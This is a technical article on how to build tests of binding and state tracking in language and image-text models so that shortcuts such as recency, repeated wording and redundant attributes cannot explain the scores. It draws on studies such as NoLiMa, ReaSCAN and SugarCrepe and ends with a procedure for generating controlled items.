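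The studies differ on which old value tends to appear in wrong answers. Chattaraj and Raj found that, in short lists, wrong answers to questions about the latest value came mostly from near the start. Guo and colleagues found that more recent old values were favored. The most recent of eight accounted for 44% of old-value errors, when an even spread would give 12.5%. The protocols differ in several ways, so neither pattern is likely to hold for every list.

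Losing the current value isn't the main cause. When Qwen2.5-7B gave an old value, a probe on its activations still assigned the current one an average probability of 85%. Guo and colleagues explain the error with a simplified one-layer model, in which each value attracts attention according to a score. If all k old values have the same score and the current value's score is higher by Δ, the current value wins with probability

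P(current) = 1 / (1 + k·e^(−Δ/T)),

where T controls how strongly a higher score is favoured. With Δ/T = 3, the current value wins 95% of the time against one old value, but only 24% of the time against 64. Nothing about the current value has changed, but it has more competitors. Shifting attention from old values to the current one corrected 678 of 711 old-value errors in Qwen2.5-3B, although the method had to know the current value in advance.

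Stronger models can still fail when the changes depend on one another. Guo and colleagues wrote logs of 2,048 operations that pass items between 16 slots. The latest mention is not enough in these logs, because the line that last changes a slot needn't name the item it receives. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions about the final contents correctly, and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18, with nine more responses cut off by the output limit. Both answered all 40 correctly when given the final contents directly. Newer models have since replaced these two.

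### Controlling for recency and first mention

Asking about each entity with equal frequency removes the simplest recency rule, but not the rule of copying initial values. The boxes task and Alchemy both covered their entities evenly, yet many of their questions were about entities that had not changed. A designer also has to balance questions about changed and unchanged entities. If half the questions are about changed entities, copying the initial value scores at most 50%, unless some of those entities return to their initial state.

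Chattaraj and Raj asked for both first and latest values, so a solver can't answer every question correctly by always choosing the same end of the list. But if the attributes have separate vocabularies, a solver can still read "first" or "latest" in the question and take the first or last word of the right type. A shared vocabulary would remove that shortcut.

A test can separate the latest mention from the latest update by mentioning an old value again without changing the current one. *When Old Facts Return* (2026) brings back old values in this way and keeps the current value the same in all 130 questions. The wording has to be clear, because someone who mentions an old preference may be returning to it. Guo and colleagues therefore explicitly called the old value outdated. Moving such a sentence closer to the question, without changing any words, made Qwen2.5-7B answer with the old value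 36.7% of the time, up from 14.8%. GPT-4o never answered with the old value, whichever position the sentence was in.

These mentions also have to vary. If every text ends by repeating an earlier city, a solver can learn to reject the last city mentioned. If irrelevant mentions always repeat earlier cities, it can choose the most recently introduced city. Some texts should therefore mention a new city without an update ("Ben hopes to visit Accra"), and others should make an earlier city current again ("Ben moves back to Lima").

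A multi-attribute test should also update the entity's other attributes. In Version B, "Ben moves to Accra" could be followed by "Ben starts working in Sofia." A solver that ignores the relation and answers with the last city given for Ben would then get his home wrong. If the last update is equally likely to concern each of the m relations, whichever one the question asks about, this solver scores 1/m. The dialogues in Guo and colleagues come close to this design, with one user who changes preferences for meals, music and ways of learning. Same-entity errors still occurred, even though each preference has its own vocabulary. For example, one model answered "pescatarian" when asked for the user's current music genre.

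Finally, a test should report accuracy by the number of updates relevant to the question, not the total in the text. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Llama-3.1-70B scored 91% after one relevant operation and 57% after seven when the prompt included two worked examples. Without examples or instructions, it scored 29% after one operation and 56% after two. The number of updates can't explain that rise, so a test should also report results for unchanged and empty boxes separately. In the same paper, many of CodeLlama's errors came from empty boxes, because the model often failed to answer "nothing".

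## How does wording shared by the question and the text help?

When a program writes both the text and the questions from one template, they tend to share phrases. If the text says "Ana lives in Lima" and the prompt ends "Ana lives in", a model can complete the prompt by copying whatever followed the same three words earlier. Using a shared word list or shuffling the facts doesn't prevent this, because the copying doesn't depend on word type or the order of the facts.

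### Induction heads

Transformers have a well-studied mechanism for this kind of copying. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe attention heads that complete the pattern [A][B] … [A] with [B], whatever tokens A and B are. They call these induction heads. In small models, two heads in different layers produce the behaviour together:

1. The first head copies information about each token into the token after it, so the activations at "Lima" now record that "in" came just before.
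2. At the "in" that ends the prompt, the second head looks for a token whose record matches "in". It finds "Lima" and makes "Lima" more likely as the next word.

An induction head can match several recent tokens as well as the last one. The match doesn't depend on what the tokens mean, so researchers use random tokens to identify these heads. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) shows a model a random sequence twice. It scores each head by how much attention the head gives, from a token in the second copy, to the token that followed the same token in the first copy.

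Olsson and colleagues found strong causal evidence for the role of these heads in small attention-only models, but mostly correlational evidence in large models. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the mechanism in larger models as more complex but still based on retrieval from repeated sequences.

### Two cases

A text might give one fact per person: "Ana lives in Oslo. Ben lives in Lima. Cleo lives in Cairo." If the prompt ends "Ben lives in", matching only the word "in" leaves three candidates, but matching all three words leaves only Lima. A rule that copies what followed the longest repeated string therefore scores 100% without any binding, and it would do as well if the names and verbs were nonsense.

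In Version B, Ben's sentence is "Ben was born in Quito, lives in Dakar and works in Rome." The string "Ben lives in" never occurs in the text. The longest string at the end of the prompt that does occur there is "lives in", which appears once for each person, so the rule can't determine whether the answer is Lima, Dakar or Turin. The overlap identifies the relation, but the model still needs the entity to pick the right city.

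The rule does better on birthplaces because "Ben was born in" occurs in the text. With n people and m relations, it scores 100% on the fact that directly follows the name and 1/n on the rest. Its average is therefore (1 + (m − 1)/n)/m, or 56% in Version B. Shuffling each person's facts doesn't change this average, because one fact always directly follows the name. Putting a few words between the name and the first fact removes the advantage.

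A third rule uses both kinds of overlap. It finds "Ben" and copies what follows the next "lives in". The table compares the three rules. Its last column covers prompts that paraphrase "lives in" but keep only the word "in", such as "Ben resides in".

| What the rule copies | One fact each | Version B | Version B, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| A word that followed "in" | 33% | 11% | 11% |
| What followed the longest repeated string | 100% | 56% | 11% |
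| What followed the relation phrase after the name | 100% | 100% | 33% |

The third rule falls to 33% because, without a matching phrase, it can only pick at random among Ben's three cities. Repeating the relation phrase therefore has much the same effect as giving each relation its own vocabulary, because both identify the column and the model only has to find the row.

Most questions have to name the person they are about, and recognising that the Ben in the question is the Ben in the text is part of the task. With a shared vocabulary and shuffled facts, matching the name alone scores only 1/m, so a designer can leave the shared name in and concentrate on the relation phrase.

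Changing only the text can also make the third rule fail. In "Ben, whose sister lives in Accra, was born in Quito and lives in Dakar", the first "lives in" after Ben's name is followed by his sister's city instead of his.

### Paraphrased relations

The obvious control is to ask "Which city does Ben call home?" when the text says "lives in". This removes the literal match, but language models can still match the phrases by meaning. Olsson and colleagues suggested that induction heads might have a "fuzzy" form that matches similar words, not only identical ones.

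*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) identifies two largely separate sets of attention heads. Token induction heads copy text piece by piece, while concept induction heads copy whole words by meaning. In one experiment, a prompt listed ten words and then began a parallel list of translations, synonyms or exact copies. Disabling the token heads in Llama-2-7B left it unable to copy nonsense but still able to translate, and disabling the concept heads had the opposite effect. With 32 token heads disabled, the model paraphrased a sentence it had been asked to repeat. These experiments concern copying words, not choosing between relations, but they make it likely that a model can match "resides in" to "lives in" without a shared verb.

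I would not count that as a shortcut, because knowing that the two phrases mean the same thing is part of knowing the relation. With the control, the model has to find the column by meaning instead of by spelling, and it still has to find the row.

Paraphrasing the facts in a text can give away the answer if the question reuses the wording of the fact it asks about. In an example from Dai and colleagues, Sean "currently resides in Perm" and Jose "is now living in Berlin". A direct question that ends "Jose is now living in" repeats a phrase the text uses only for Jose, so the phrase alone is enough to pick out Berlin. It would not be enough if the text used "living in" for both men. The program should therefore choose the question's wording independently of the wording of the fact it asks about. Kim and Schuster's AltForms variant changes the wording between the worked examples and the test,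 which doesn't affect overlap between a question and its own text.

### Reversed questions and descriptions

Forward copying fails on "Who lives in Dakar?" because the words after "lives in Dakar" in the text are "and works in Rome". *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) calls tests in which the answer directly follows the keyword "forward retrieval", and argues that this pattern may make long texts seem easier to search than they are.

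The reversed question still repeats "lives in Dakar", which occurs only once in the text, so a solver can find the right sentence by matching the phrase and then pick out the name. Making Dakar someone else's birthplace as well defeats a solver that uses only which words go with which person, but not one that matches the full phrase. A reversed question therefore needs a paraphrase too.

Describing the entity by another attribute, as in "Where does the person born in Quito work?", removes the overlap on Ben's name but adds overlap on "born in Quito", which is just as easy to find. "Work" may also still match "works in". The text can also refer to an entity by description. One test that Dai and colleagues reuse from earlier work begins "The nurse lives in Singapore" and later adds "The person living in Singapore is male." The second sentence never mentions the nurse, so the model has to connect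 the two sentences through the country to find the nurse's gender.

### Questions by analogy

In their main experiments, Dai and colleagues replace the relation phrase with an example of the relation, as in "given like Sean to Perm, Jose to?" They chose this form because a direct question would let the model match the context through induction heads.

The names and the example city in the question must still occur in the text, but the question no longer contains any phrase that comes just before the answer. This is a stronger control than a paraphrase because the question has no relation phrase to match, even by meaning.

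Analogy questions still allow the shortcuts from earlier sections. In Version A, "Ana is to the flute as Ben is to what?" has only one possible answer of the right type, the drums. In Version B, the answer to "Ana is to Lima as Ben is to what?" is Dakar, which a solver can find by noticing that Lima is Ana's second city and giving Ben's second city. Analogies test the relation only if the relations share a vocabulary and each person's facts come in an independent order. The example city must also occur only once in Ana's row, or the question has two answers.

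### Invented symbols

*Can You Follow Me?* (Yang and Ettinger, 2023) tests ChatGPT with invented symbols. Its texts describe an agent that opens boxes and takes keys, and the model must report the state of ten boxes and ten keys. In the ordinary version, the step "Open BOX-4" leads to the state OPENED(BOX-4), so a model could copy most of the state from the step. In the other version, random strings replace OPENED and BOX, and the instructions define them. For example, NvSWxzvJb(jqC-2)=True means that box jqC-2 has been opened. Each test item has new strings, so the model cannot rely on associations learned in training.

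The box's name still matches, because the steps also use the name jqC-2. Only the link between the verb "open" and its symbol has to come from the instructions. The design thus removes the shared wording for the relation but keeps it for the entity.

Invented symbols didn't consistently make the task harder. With two, three and five worked examples, ChatGPT got all 20 states right for 22%, 34% and 36% of items in ordinary language, and for 19%, 22% and 52% of items with invented symbols. Each figure comes from 50 items, so even the largest difference, 16 points, is about 1.6 times its standard error.

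A second manipulation had a clearer effect. When the instructions reversed the meaning of "true" and "false" or of the statements themselves, ChatGPT's scores in ordinary language fell to 10% or less. Its scores with invented symbols were higher in all six comparisons, at 12% to 20%. ChatGPT had apparently kept interpreting familiar words in their usual sense despite the instructions. Yang and Ettinger acknowledge that simple string rules and a table of states would solve every item, so the symbols do not remove every shortcut. The 2023 version of ChatGPT they tested was also far weaker than current models.

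To use this control in a binding test, a designer would put the invented word in only the text or only the question and define it in the prompt. If "zorvs in" replaced "lives in" in both, a model could match the new phrase as easily as the old one.

### NoLiMa

The best-known test without shared wording is *NoLiMa* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025). It adapts the "needle in a haystack" test, which hides one relevant sentence, the needle, in a long irrelevant text and asks about it. The question usually repeats the needle's words, but *NoLiMa* removes this overlap.

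One of their needles reads "Actually, Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum," and the question is "Which character has been to Helsinki?" The only link between them is that the museum is in Helsinki. Some of the 58 question-needle pairs require one more inference than others. For a needle that describes Stuart as a vegan, the one-hop question is who can't eat fish-based meals. The two-hop question is who can't eat Brandade, which also requires knowing that the dish contains fish.

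Modarressi and colleagues measured word overlap with ROUGE-1 precision, the share of a question's words that also occur in the relevant text. The overlap was about 0.07 in their test, compared with about 0.9 in the original needle test.

In short texts, the strongest models did very well. GPT-4o scored 99.3%, but this fell to 69.7% at 32,000 tokens, and most of the other models fell below half their short-text scores. A comparison using Llama 3.3 70B shows how much the wording mattered at that length:

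| Question, at 32,000 tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Direct, repeating the needle's words | 98.5% |
| One-hop | 56.2% |
| Two-hop | 25.9% |

The needles also come in two orders, with the name before or after the clue. Needles with the name after the clue were harder, although forward copying would make them easier. A likely reason is that the activations at "Kiasma" can include Yuki's name only if the name came first.

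Shared wording can also mislead a model. When Modarressi and colleagues added an irrelevant sentence containing the question's keyword, accuracy fell further. A binding test could likewise describe the wrong person with the question's exact phrase and the right person with a paraphrase.

### Newer results

Recent models have closed much of the gap. Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, tested a small part of NoLiMa at lengths of up to a million characters. The scores at that length are for answers without written reasoning or citations:

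| Model | One-hop | Two-hop |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 94% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 81% |
| GPT-4.1 | 88% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 38% |
| GLM-5.2 | 50% | 25% |

Each score is based on 16 cases, so one answer changes it by about six points. GPT-5 is no longer among the newest models, and its results already show that a model can retrieve information from very long texts even without a literal match between the question and the text.

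Small models still have trouble with NoLiMa, especially at longer context lengths. In *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B scored 36.7% at 4,000 tokens and 17.2% at 32,000, and Qwen3-4B fell from 30.6% to 4.0% over the same range.

In *CoRA-Bench*, Pardawala, Sukhani and colleagues (2026) tested something close to a partial solver for word overlap. They gave search programs texts of about 128,000 tokens adapted from NoLiMa and let them keep up to 64,000. BM25, which ranks passages by the words they share with the question, kept the needle (the sentence needed to answer the question) 46.7% of the time. Keeping half the text at random would do about as well, so the benchmark does remove the cue from shared wording. A program that compares passages by meaning kept the needle 90.8% of the time.

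The same experiments show that finding the sentence was a large part of the difficulty for one small model. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored 0.57% on the questions when given the whole text, and 27.4% when another program first cut the text down to sentences it selected as relevant.

### What carries over to binding

NoLiMa shows that repeated wording can greatly affect a model's score, and that a direct question can hide a weakness. Its results are weaker evidence about binding, because each needle gives only one fact about one person. A solver that finds the right sentence can answer with the only name in it, without having to distinguish Yuki's museum from Stuart's, or the museum Yuki lives near from one that Yuki dislikes.

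The decline with length is also mostly irrelevant to Version B, which has only three sentences. The comparable NoLiMa result is the high score on short texts. Length would matter for a binding test with hundreds of people, where the model has to search for the right row.

Background knowledge is another difference. *Context Rot* (2025), a report from Chroma, which sells search software for AI systems, calculates that 72.4% of NoLiMa's pairs require outside knowledge. For example, a model may fail because it doesn't know where the Kiasma museum is. A binding test can remove the overlap by replacing "lives in" with "resides in", which requires only vocabulary, so a model is much less likely to fail for lack of knowledge.

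### Is the paraphrased question simply harder?

A paraphrase also adds a step, because the model has to recognise that two phrases mean the same thing. An analogy adds more, because the model has to infer the relation from an example before using it. A lower score on either might come from this extra work rather than from weaker binding.

Two results from Banerjee and colleagues support the objection. Asking for step-by-step reasoning improved accuracy by 27.2 points on two-hop questions and 8.5 points on one-hop questions, compared with a prompt that asked for citations. When both prompts required citations, the gains were 12.3 and 2.2 points. Extra inferences evidently lower accuracy when a model has to answer at once.

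Other results suggest that the extra step is not the whole explanation. Step-by-step reasoning raised Llama 3.3 70B's one-hop score at 32,000 tokens only from 56.2% to 60.6%. Modarressi and colleagues also turned the questions into multiple choice, which puts the right name into the question but leaves the inference in place. The model then scored 93% on one-hop questions and 87% on two-hop questions. It could evidently make the inference once a name led it to the sentence. (This comparison is cleanest if the wrong names also occur in the text, because otherwise a solver can choose the only name it finds there.)

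Chroma kept each question and needle fixed and changed only the amount of irrelevant text. The better models did well in short texts even when the question and needle were dissimilar, so they could make the required inference. As the text grew longer, their accuracy fell faster on dissimilar pairs than on similar ones. These results don't distinguish between the two explanations in a binding test, where the text is short and the competing information is facts about other people.

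A matched comparison would vary only the wording and keep the table and requested cell the same. Half the texts would use "lives in" and half "resides in", and each text would be paired with a question in each phrase. Both phrases would then occur equally often in texts and questions, so the difference between matching and non-matching pairs couldn't come from one phrase being rarer or harder.

That difference would still include the effect of having to recognise the paraphrase. To estimate this effect, the experimenter could repeat the comparison with texts about Ben alone, padded to the same length. The model would still have to use the phrase to choose among Ben's three cities, but it couldn't confuse him with anyone else.

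Suppose a model scores 90% on the full table when the wording matches, and changing the wording lowers its score on the Ben-only texts from 100% to 95%. If recognising the paraphrase and finding Ben's facts are independent steps, the model should score about 0.90 × 0.95, or 86%, on the full table with changed wording. A score near 86% would support the objection, while a score of 60% would suggest that the repeated phrase had been helping the model find the right person's fact.

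The wrong answers would provide a second check. A model that identifies Ben but doesn't match the paraphrase to the right relation should choose Quito or Rome, which are same-entity errors. If it answers Lima or Turin, it has identified the right relation but the wrong person.

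## When does one attribute pick out the entity on its own?

A question can name more attributes than a model needs to answer it. In Version A, only Ben is a baker and only Ben plays the drums, so a solver can answer "Who works as a baker and plays the drums?" using only "baker". This strategy scores 100% without ever linking two attributes to the same person. The same is true for any text where no attribute occurs twice.

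Letting attributes repeat at random helps, but less than one might expect.

### How often the second attribute is redundant

Suppose a scene contains a red square and d distractors, and the question is where the red square is. If each distractor has one of c equally likely colours, the probability that none of them is red is (1 − 1/c)^d. With four colours and three distractors, this is 0.75³, or 42%. In those scenes, "red" alone is enough to find the target.

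Longer word lists make it more likely that one attribute identifies the entity on its own. With ten colours and three distractors, colour alone is enough 73% of the time, so a designer who enlarges the vocabulary to make a test harder also makes the second attribute needed less often.

The program must also avoid creating a second red square, because the question would then have two answers. With four colours and four shapes, this leaves 15 kinds of distractor, of which three are red and three are square. "Red" is now enough on its own with probability (12/15)^d, "square" is enough with the same probability, and either word alone is enough with probability (9/15)^d. Both words are necessary with probability 1 − 2(0.8)^d + 0.6^d. The last column of the table gives the expected score of a partial solver that ignores shape and picks at random among the red objects.

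| Random distractors | "Red" is enough | Both words are necessary | Solver that ignores shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0% | 90% |
| 3 | 51% | 19% | 74% |
| 6 | 26% | 52% | 56% |
| 12 | 7% | 86% | 36% |

Even with twelve random distractors, 14% of the questions can be answered from one word. Choosing two distractors that each share a different attribute with the target, such as a red circle and a blue square when the target is a red square, makes both words necessary every time.

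### The audit of gSCAN

gSCAN, a test from 2020, gives a model a command such as "walk to the red square cautiously" and a grid of coloured shapes. The model must output the steps that take an agent to the right shape. Some test sets hold back a combination during training to find out whether the model can put familiar words together in a new way. In one, the model has met "yellow" and "square" in commands, but never "yellow square".

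Wu, Ong and colleagues (2021), in *ReaSCAN*, found that the grid made both words necessary in 62.7% of the examples in this test set. The figure was 62.5% in a second test set, where the targets were red squares and no red square had been a target in training.

The way gSCAN chooses distractors explains these figures almost exactly. For a command about a yellow square, the program lists all the other combinations of colour and shape and picks half of them at random. With four colours and three shapes, there are 11 alternatives. We get the right-hand column below by counting the ways to pick five of them.

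| What identifies the yellow square | Audit | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Only colour and shape together | 62.7% | 61.9% |
| Colour alone, but not shape | 25.2% | 26.0% |
| Shape alone, but not colour | 10.6% | 10.8% |
| Either one | 1.4% | 1.3% |

A designer could therefore have predicted the redundancy before running any model. Under the same assumptions, a solver that ignored shape and picked among the yellow objects would find the target 61% of the time.

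The audit also found that word order didn't matter, because every command has one verb, one description of an object and at most one adverb. Someone given the words of "walk to the red square cautiously" in any order could still work out what to do, so a model could treat the command as an unordered set of words.

The chance of guessing the target also depended on the command. "The circle" came with only one distractor, so a random choice would be right half the time. A command that named a colour and a shape came with about five distractors, which lowers the chance to about one in six. A higher score on short commands would therefore be weak evidence that longer ones are harder to understand.

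### Distractors that compete with the target

Wu and colleagues built ReaSCAN to fix these problems. Its commands can describe the target by its relation to other objects, and the program adds distractors that a model would choose if it misread part of the command. In one example, the target is in the same column as a blue cylinder and the same row as a small red circle.

| Type of distractor | Example | Solver that it catches |
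|---|---|---|
| Attribute-based | An object that would be the target if "blue cylinder" were "blue circle" | One that ignores "cylinder" |
| Isomorphism-based | An object that would be the target if the command said "red cylinder" and "small blue circle" | One that knows the words but not which belong together |
| Relation-based | An object in the same column as a blue cylinder, but not in the same row as a small red circle | One that uses only the first relation |

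The isomorphism-based distractor is the most important for binding. It fits a command made of the same words in a different arrangement, so it can't be distinguished from the target by the words alone, without their order. The program then checks that only one object in the grid fits the actual command.

ReaSCAN doesn't guarantee that every word in a command is needed to identify the target. A complete set of distractors for a command with two relations could require more than 600 objects, but ReaSCAN's grids hold at most 16. The program adds relation-based distractors to almost all such grids, but attribute-based ones to only about 60%, and each of these covers a change to only one attribute.

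The same distractors work in text. For "Who was born in Quito and lives in Dakar?", a program could add three people: one born in Quito who lives in Turin, to catch models that check only the birthplace; one born in Hanoi who lives in Dakar, to catch models that check only the residence; and one born in Dakar who lives in Quito, to catch models that look for both cities but ignore which is the birthplace.

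But this creates a new shortcut. The right answer is now the only person who shares a birthplace with one person and a home with another, so a solver can find that person without reading the question. To avoid this, the program can take three cities and create one person for each of the six ways to choose a birthplace and a different home. Every birthplace and every home then occurs twice, and every person has a counterpart with the two cities reversed, so this pattern no longer singles out the answer. A solver that uses only the birthplace scores 50%, and so does one that uses both cities without distinguishing birthplace from home.

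### What happened to the scores

Wu and colleagues tested two models that had done well on gSCAN. One processed the grid with a convolutional network, which works on small patches of an image, and the other represented the objects as a graph. An answer counted as correct only if the whole sequence of steps was right, so random steps scored about 0.1%. In the table, training and test examples come from the same distribution, and the gSCAN scores come from the models' original papers.

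| Test | Convolutional model | Graph model |
|---|---|---|
| gSCAN | 97.7% | 98.6% |
| ReaSCAN, no relations | 93.6% | 97.9% |
| ReaSCAN, one relation | 61.3% | 97.2% |
| ReaSCAN, two relations | 52.8% | 96.9% |
| Two relations, random distractors only | 89.8% | 98.0% |

The last two rows are the most useful comparison because they use the same kind of command and differ only in the distractors. Competitive distractors lowered the convolutional model's score by 37 points. Its three training runs varied widely (standard deviation 14.6 points), but not enough to explain the drop. The graph model lost only one point. The two models seemed nearly equal with random distractors but were 44 points apart with competitive ones.

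Wu and colleagues trained a separate copy of each model for each ReaSCAN row, so the drop could have two causes. The convolutional model may have learned a shortcut from the random grids, or the competitive grids may have been harder for it to learn from. Taking the copy trained on random grids and testing it on competitive grids would help distinguish between these causes.

Both models did worse on combinations withheld from training. When the target was a red square, which it had never been in training, the graph model scored 42.1% and the convolutional model 14.7%.

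Transformers later closed most of this gap. Sikarwar, Patel and Goyal (2022), in *When Can Transformers Ground and Compose*, trained one that scored 93.1% on the red squares and 99.6% on "yellow square". It averaged 82.2% over all seven sets of withheld combinations, compared with 60.5% for the graph model. When the command included the target's location, the transformer scored 99.9% on every set, so its remaining errors came from finding the target, not planning the route.

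Sikarwar and colleagues also found two faults in ReaSCAN itself. The first occurred when a shape was in the corner of a box, because the standard input added together the numbers describing each. The sum of "red circle" and "blue box" is the same as the sum of "blue circle" and "red box", so the binding was lost before the input reached the model. Giving boxes their own part of the input raised the score from 72.7% to 86.0% on one set, which used the relation "inside of".

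The second fault explains the transformer's worst result, 27.3% on commands with nested relations. In "the square in the same row as the cylinder that is in the same column as a circle", the last relation describes the cylinder. In the training commands, the last relation always described the target and followed the word "and". Nothing in training showed that "that is" should be read differently from "and". Transformers trained on amended data did generalise to deeper nesting.

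*NeSyCoCo* (2024), which combines a neural network with symbolic rules, beat earlier non-symbolic methods on new pairings of objects or relations and on longer commands, and was competitive with them on new combinations of attributes. *Can LLM find the green circle?* (2023) uses *ReaSCAN* as a text test by describing the grid to a language model by its attributes and their values.

### Swapped captions in image-text models

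Tests of image-text models have the same problem. *Common Data Properties Limit Object-Attribute Binding in CLIP* (Gurung, Hoffmann and Brox, 2025) gives the example of a picture of a yellow submarine and a blue bus. A model can reject the caption "a yellow submarine and a green bus" because nothing in the picture is green. To reject "a blue submarine and a yellow bus", it has to match each colour to the right vehicle, because this caption contains the same words as the correct one. A solver that only recognises the words scores 50% when choosing between these two captions.

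OpenAI's CLIP model turns an image and a caption into one vector each and compares the vectors' directions. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) tested whether CLIP could match pictures of two objects to the right caption rather than one with the attributes swapped. CLIP scored 50–58% on three artificial datasets, but simple probes could read the attribute of a named object with at least 95% accuracy from the image vector alone and at least 99% from the caption vector. Applying a single linear transformation to the caption vectors, trained on other pairings, raised the swap scores to 94–97%.

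The information was therefore in both vectors, but CLIP's comparison didn't use it. *Revisiting Compositionality in Dual-Encoder Vision-Language Models* (Miranda, Salaberria and colleagues, 2026) likewise traces much of the failure to comparing whole images with whole captions. Matching parts of the image to parts of the caption greatly improved the results without retraining CLIP's encoders.

In *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) trained small networks to predict CLIP's vectors from a list of the objects in a scene, then tested them on colour-shape combinations the networks had not seen. The predicted image vectors usually contained the right colours and shapes, but identified the right objects less than 20% of the time. CLIP seems to store each combination separately instead of applying a general rule. Similar models trained from scratch did learn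 a general rule after seeing about half of the combinations when there were 400, or about 30% when there were 2,500 or more.

Gurung and colleagues attribute CLIP's failure to a redundancy in its training. CLIP learns by matching each image in a batch to its caption, and if only one caption mentions a submarine, the model can match that caption to its image without binding any colour. They trained small CLIP models on pictures of digits with varying colours, sizes and other attributes. Models trained on data resembling ordinary captions scored 50.5% on swapped colours. Models of the same design scored 94.7% when trained on data with two objects in every picture and caption, a moderate number of attributes and neither object more prominent.

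Two results fit the formula for random distractors. Accuracy fell again when captions listed too many attributes, probably because a long enough list identifies an image without any binding. Colour was also one of the hardest attributes to bind in many of the experiments, although it was easy to recognise. It had seven possible values, while the others had two or three, so colour alone distinguished more images.

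When the objects differ in kind, naming the kind, such as "submarine", is enough to find the right one. *InstaBind-Lite* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) removes that cue by asking about several objects of the same class, such as a row of cars. The two strongest of the seven models tested, Qwen3-VL-Plus and Gemini-3.5-Flash, answered 81.5% and 80.1% of the questions correctly. They gave an answer that belonged to another object in the group on 9.3% and 5.8% of the questions, while five smaller open models averaged 19.8%.

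About 81% of these wrong answers belonged to an object next to the right one, which Xu and colleagues take as a sign of competition between neighbours. But most of the groups have only three objects, so choosing a wrong object at random would give a neighbour about 60% of the time. Only the excess over that 60%, about 21 percentage points, suggests competition.

Cropping the picture around the target also casts doubt on whether some of the errors were swaps. It reduced LLaVA-1.5's rate of apparent swaps from 34.3% to 15.2%, as expected if the other objects had caused them. InternVL3's rate hardly changed, from 13.6% to 13.4%, although the crop removed most or all of the supposed source of the colour. Some of InternVL3's errors were probably misread colours that happened to match another object's.

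### When the fix adds a shortcut

Swapping words can make the wrong caption sound odd. Earlier benchmarks contained captions such as "The grass is eating the horse", which a model can reject without using the picture. *SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found that text-only models beat the best CLIP models on nine of ten tasks in such benchmarks.

SugarCrepe replaced the rule-made captions with fluent ones from ChatGPT. It then used two text-only models, one rating plausibility and the other grammar, and kept a selection on which both scored about 50%, so neither could tell the right captions from the wrong ones.

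Other text-only models could still tell the right captions from the wrong ones. Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025), in *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar*, ran a captioning model without the pictures and counted the caption it assigned the higher probability as its choice. On swapped attributes it scored 77.6%, while CLIP, which was given the pictures, scored 64.0%. People had written the right captions and ChatGPT had written the wrong ones, and the filter removed only the differences that its two models could detect. Even a model closely related to the grammar model averaged 68.5% across the benchmark.

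This also makes improvements on SugarCrepe hard to interpret. Koishigarina and colleagues' linear transformation raised CLIP's score on SugarCrepe's swapped captions from 62% to 74%, but its training included captions with shuffled nouns and adjectives, so it may have learned to recognise odd captions. Their artificial datasets are better evidence, because "a red cube and a blue sphere" is no more natural than "a blue cube and a red sphere".

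Udandarao and colleagues recommend taking right and wrong captions from the same source and matching several images with several captions at once. For example, one image might show a yellow submarine and a blue bus, and another a blue submarine and a yellow bus, with each image's caption serving as the wrong answer for the other. A solver that ignores the images chooses the same caption both times, so it gets exactly one of the two answers right.

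## How can a test be built and scored to rule the shortcuts out?

Each control in the earlier sections removes one cue, but a model that loses one cue can often use another. For example, Version B has a shared word list, but a solver can still score 100% by counting cities. A test therefore needs all the controls at once, along with scoring that reveals any remaining shortcut.

### A generating procedure

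These steps produce one text and its questions:

1. Draw nine different cities from a single list and place them in the table at random. The word then gives no hint of the relation.
2. Fill every cell. Each answer then competes with two cities that differ from it only in the relation and two that differ only in the person, so neither the name nor the relation is enough.
3. Put the people in random order and shuffle the three facts separately for each person. Counting cities after a name then no longer identifies the relation.
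4. Word the questions with relation phrases that don't occur in the text. A solver then can't copy whatever followed the same phrase.
5. Ask about all nine cells, each in a separate prompt. The first or last city in the text is then right only once in nine questions.

The procedure might turn the facts of Version B into this text: "Cleo lives in Turin, was born in Hanoi and works in Perth. Ana was born in Oslo, works in Cairo and lives in Lima. Ben works in Rome, lives in Dakar and was born in Quito."

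The program asks "Which city is Ben's birthplace?", "Which city is Ben's home?" and "Which city is Ben's job in?", and asks the same three questions about Ana and Cleo. The facts haven't changed, so Ben's home is still Dakar.

*Legible Failures* uses the fifth step to check its probes. It keeps the eight pairings and their order fixed and asks about each entity in turn, so a probe that responds only to which words are present, or to the latest one, would score 12.5%. The probes scored above 12.5% on 15 of 16 models, by 37 points on average.

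The program should store the table, the order of the facts and the wording separately, so that a designer can change one without changing the others. *Bad Genius* (2026) does this for a benchmark of generated documents. It keeps features such as filename, folder depth and search rank separate from the records, so changing them does not affect the question or its answer.

### When two cues combine

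A solver can use any one of three cues (word type, order or repeated phrases) to work out which of Ben's cities is his home. A designer can control or ignore each cue, which makes eight possible tests. A solver that knows which cities go with which person scores 100% on the seven tests that leave at least one cue uncontrolled, and 33% on the test that controls all three.

Adding controls one at a time can therefore mislead. If a designer switches to a shared word list and the score stays the same, the model may have been using order all along. It is better to start from the fully controlled test and restore one cue at a time, because a rise in the score then suggests that the model uses that cue.

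Two cues can together reveal the answer even when neither does alone. Suppose a program has two templates. One uses European cities and puts the birthplace first, as in "Ana was born in Oslo and lives in Rome". The other uses Asian cities and puts the home first, as in "Ben lives in Hanoi and was born in Delhi". If the program uses both equally often, European cities are birthplaces half the time, and so are cities mentioned first. A solver that uses only the continent or only the order scores 50%, but one that uses both scores 100%.

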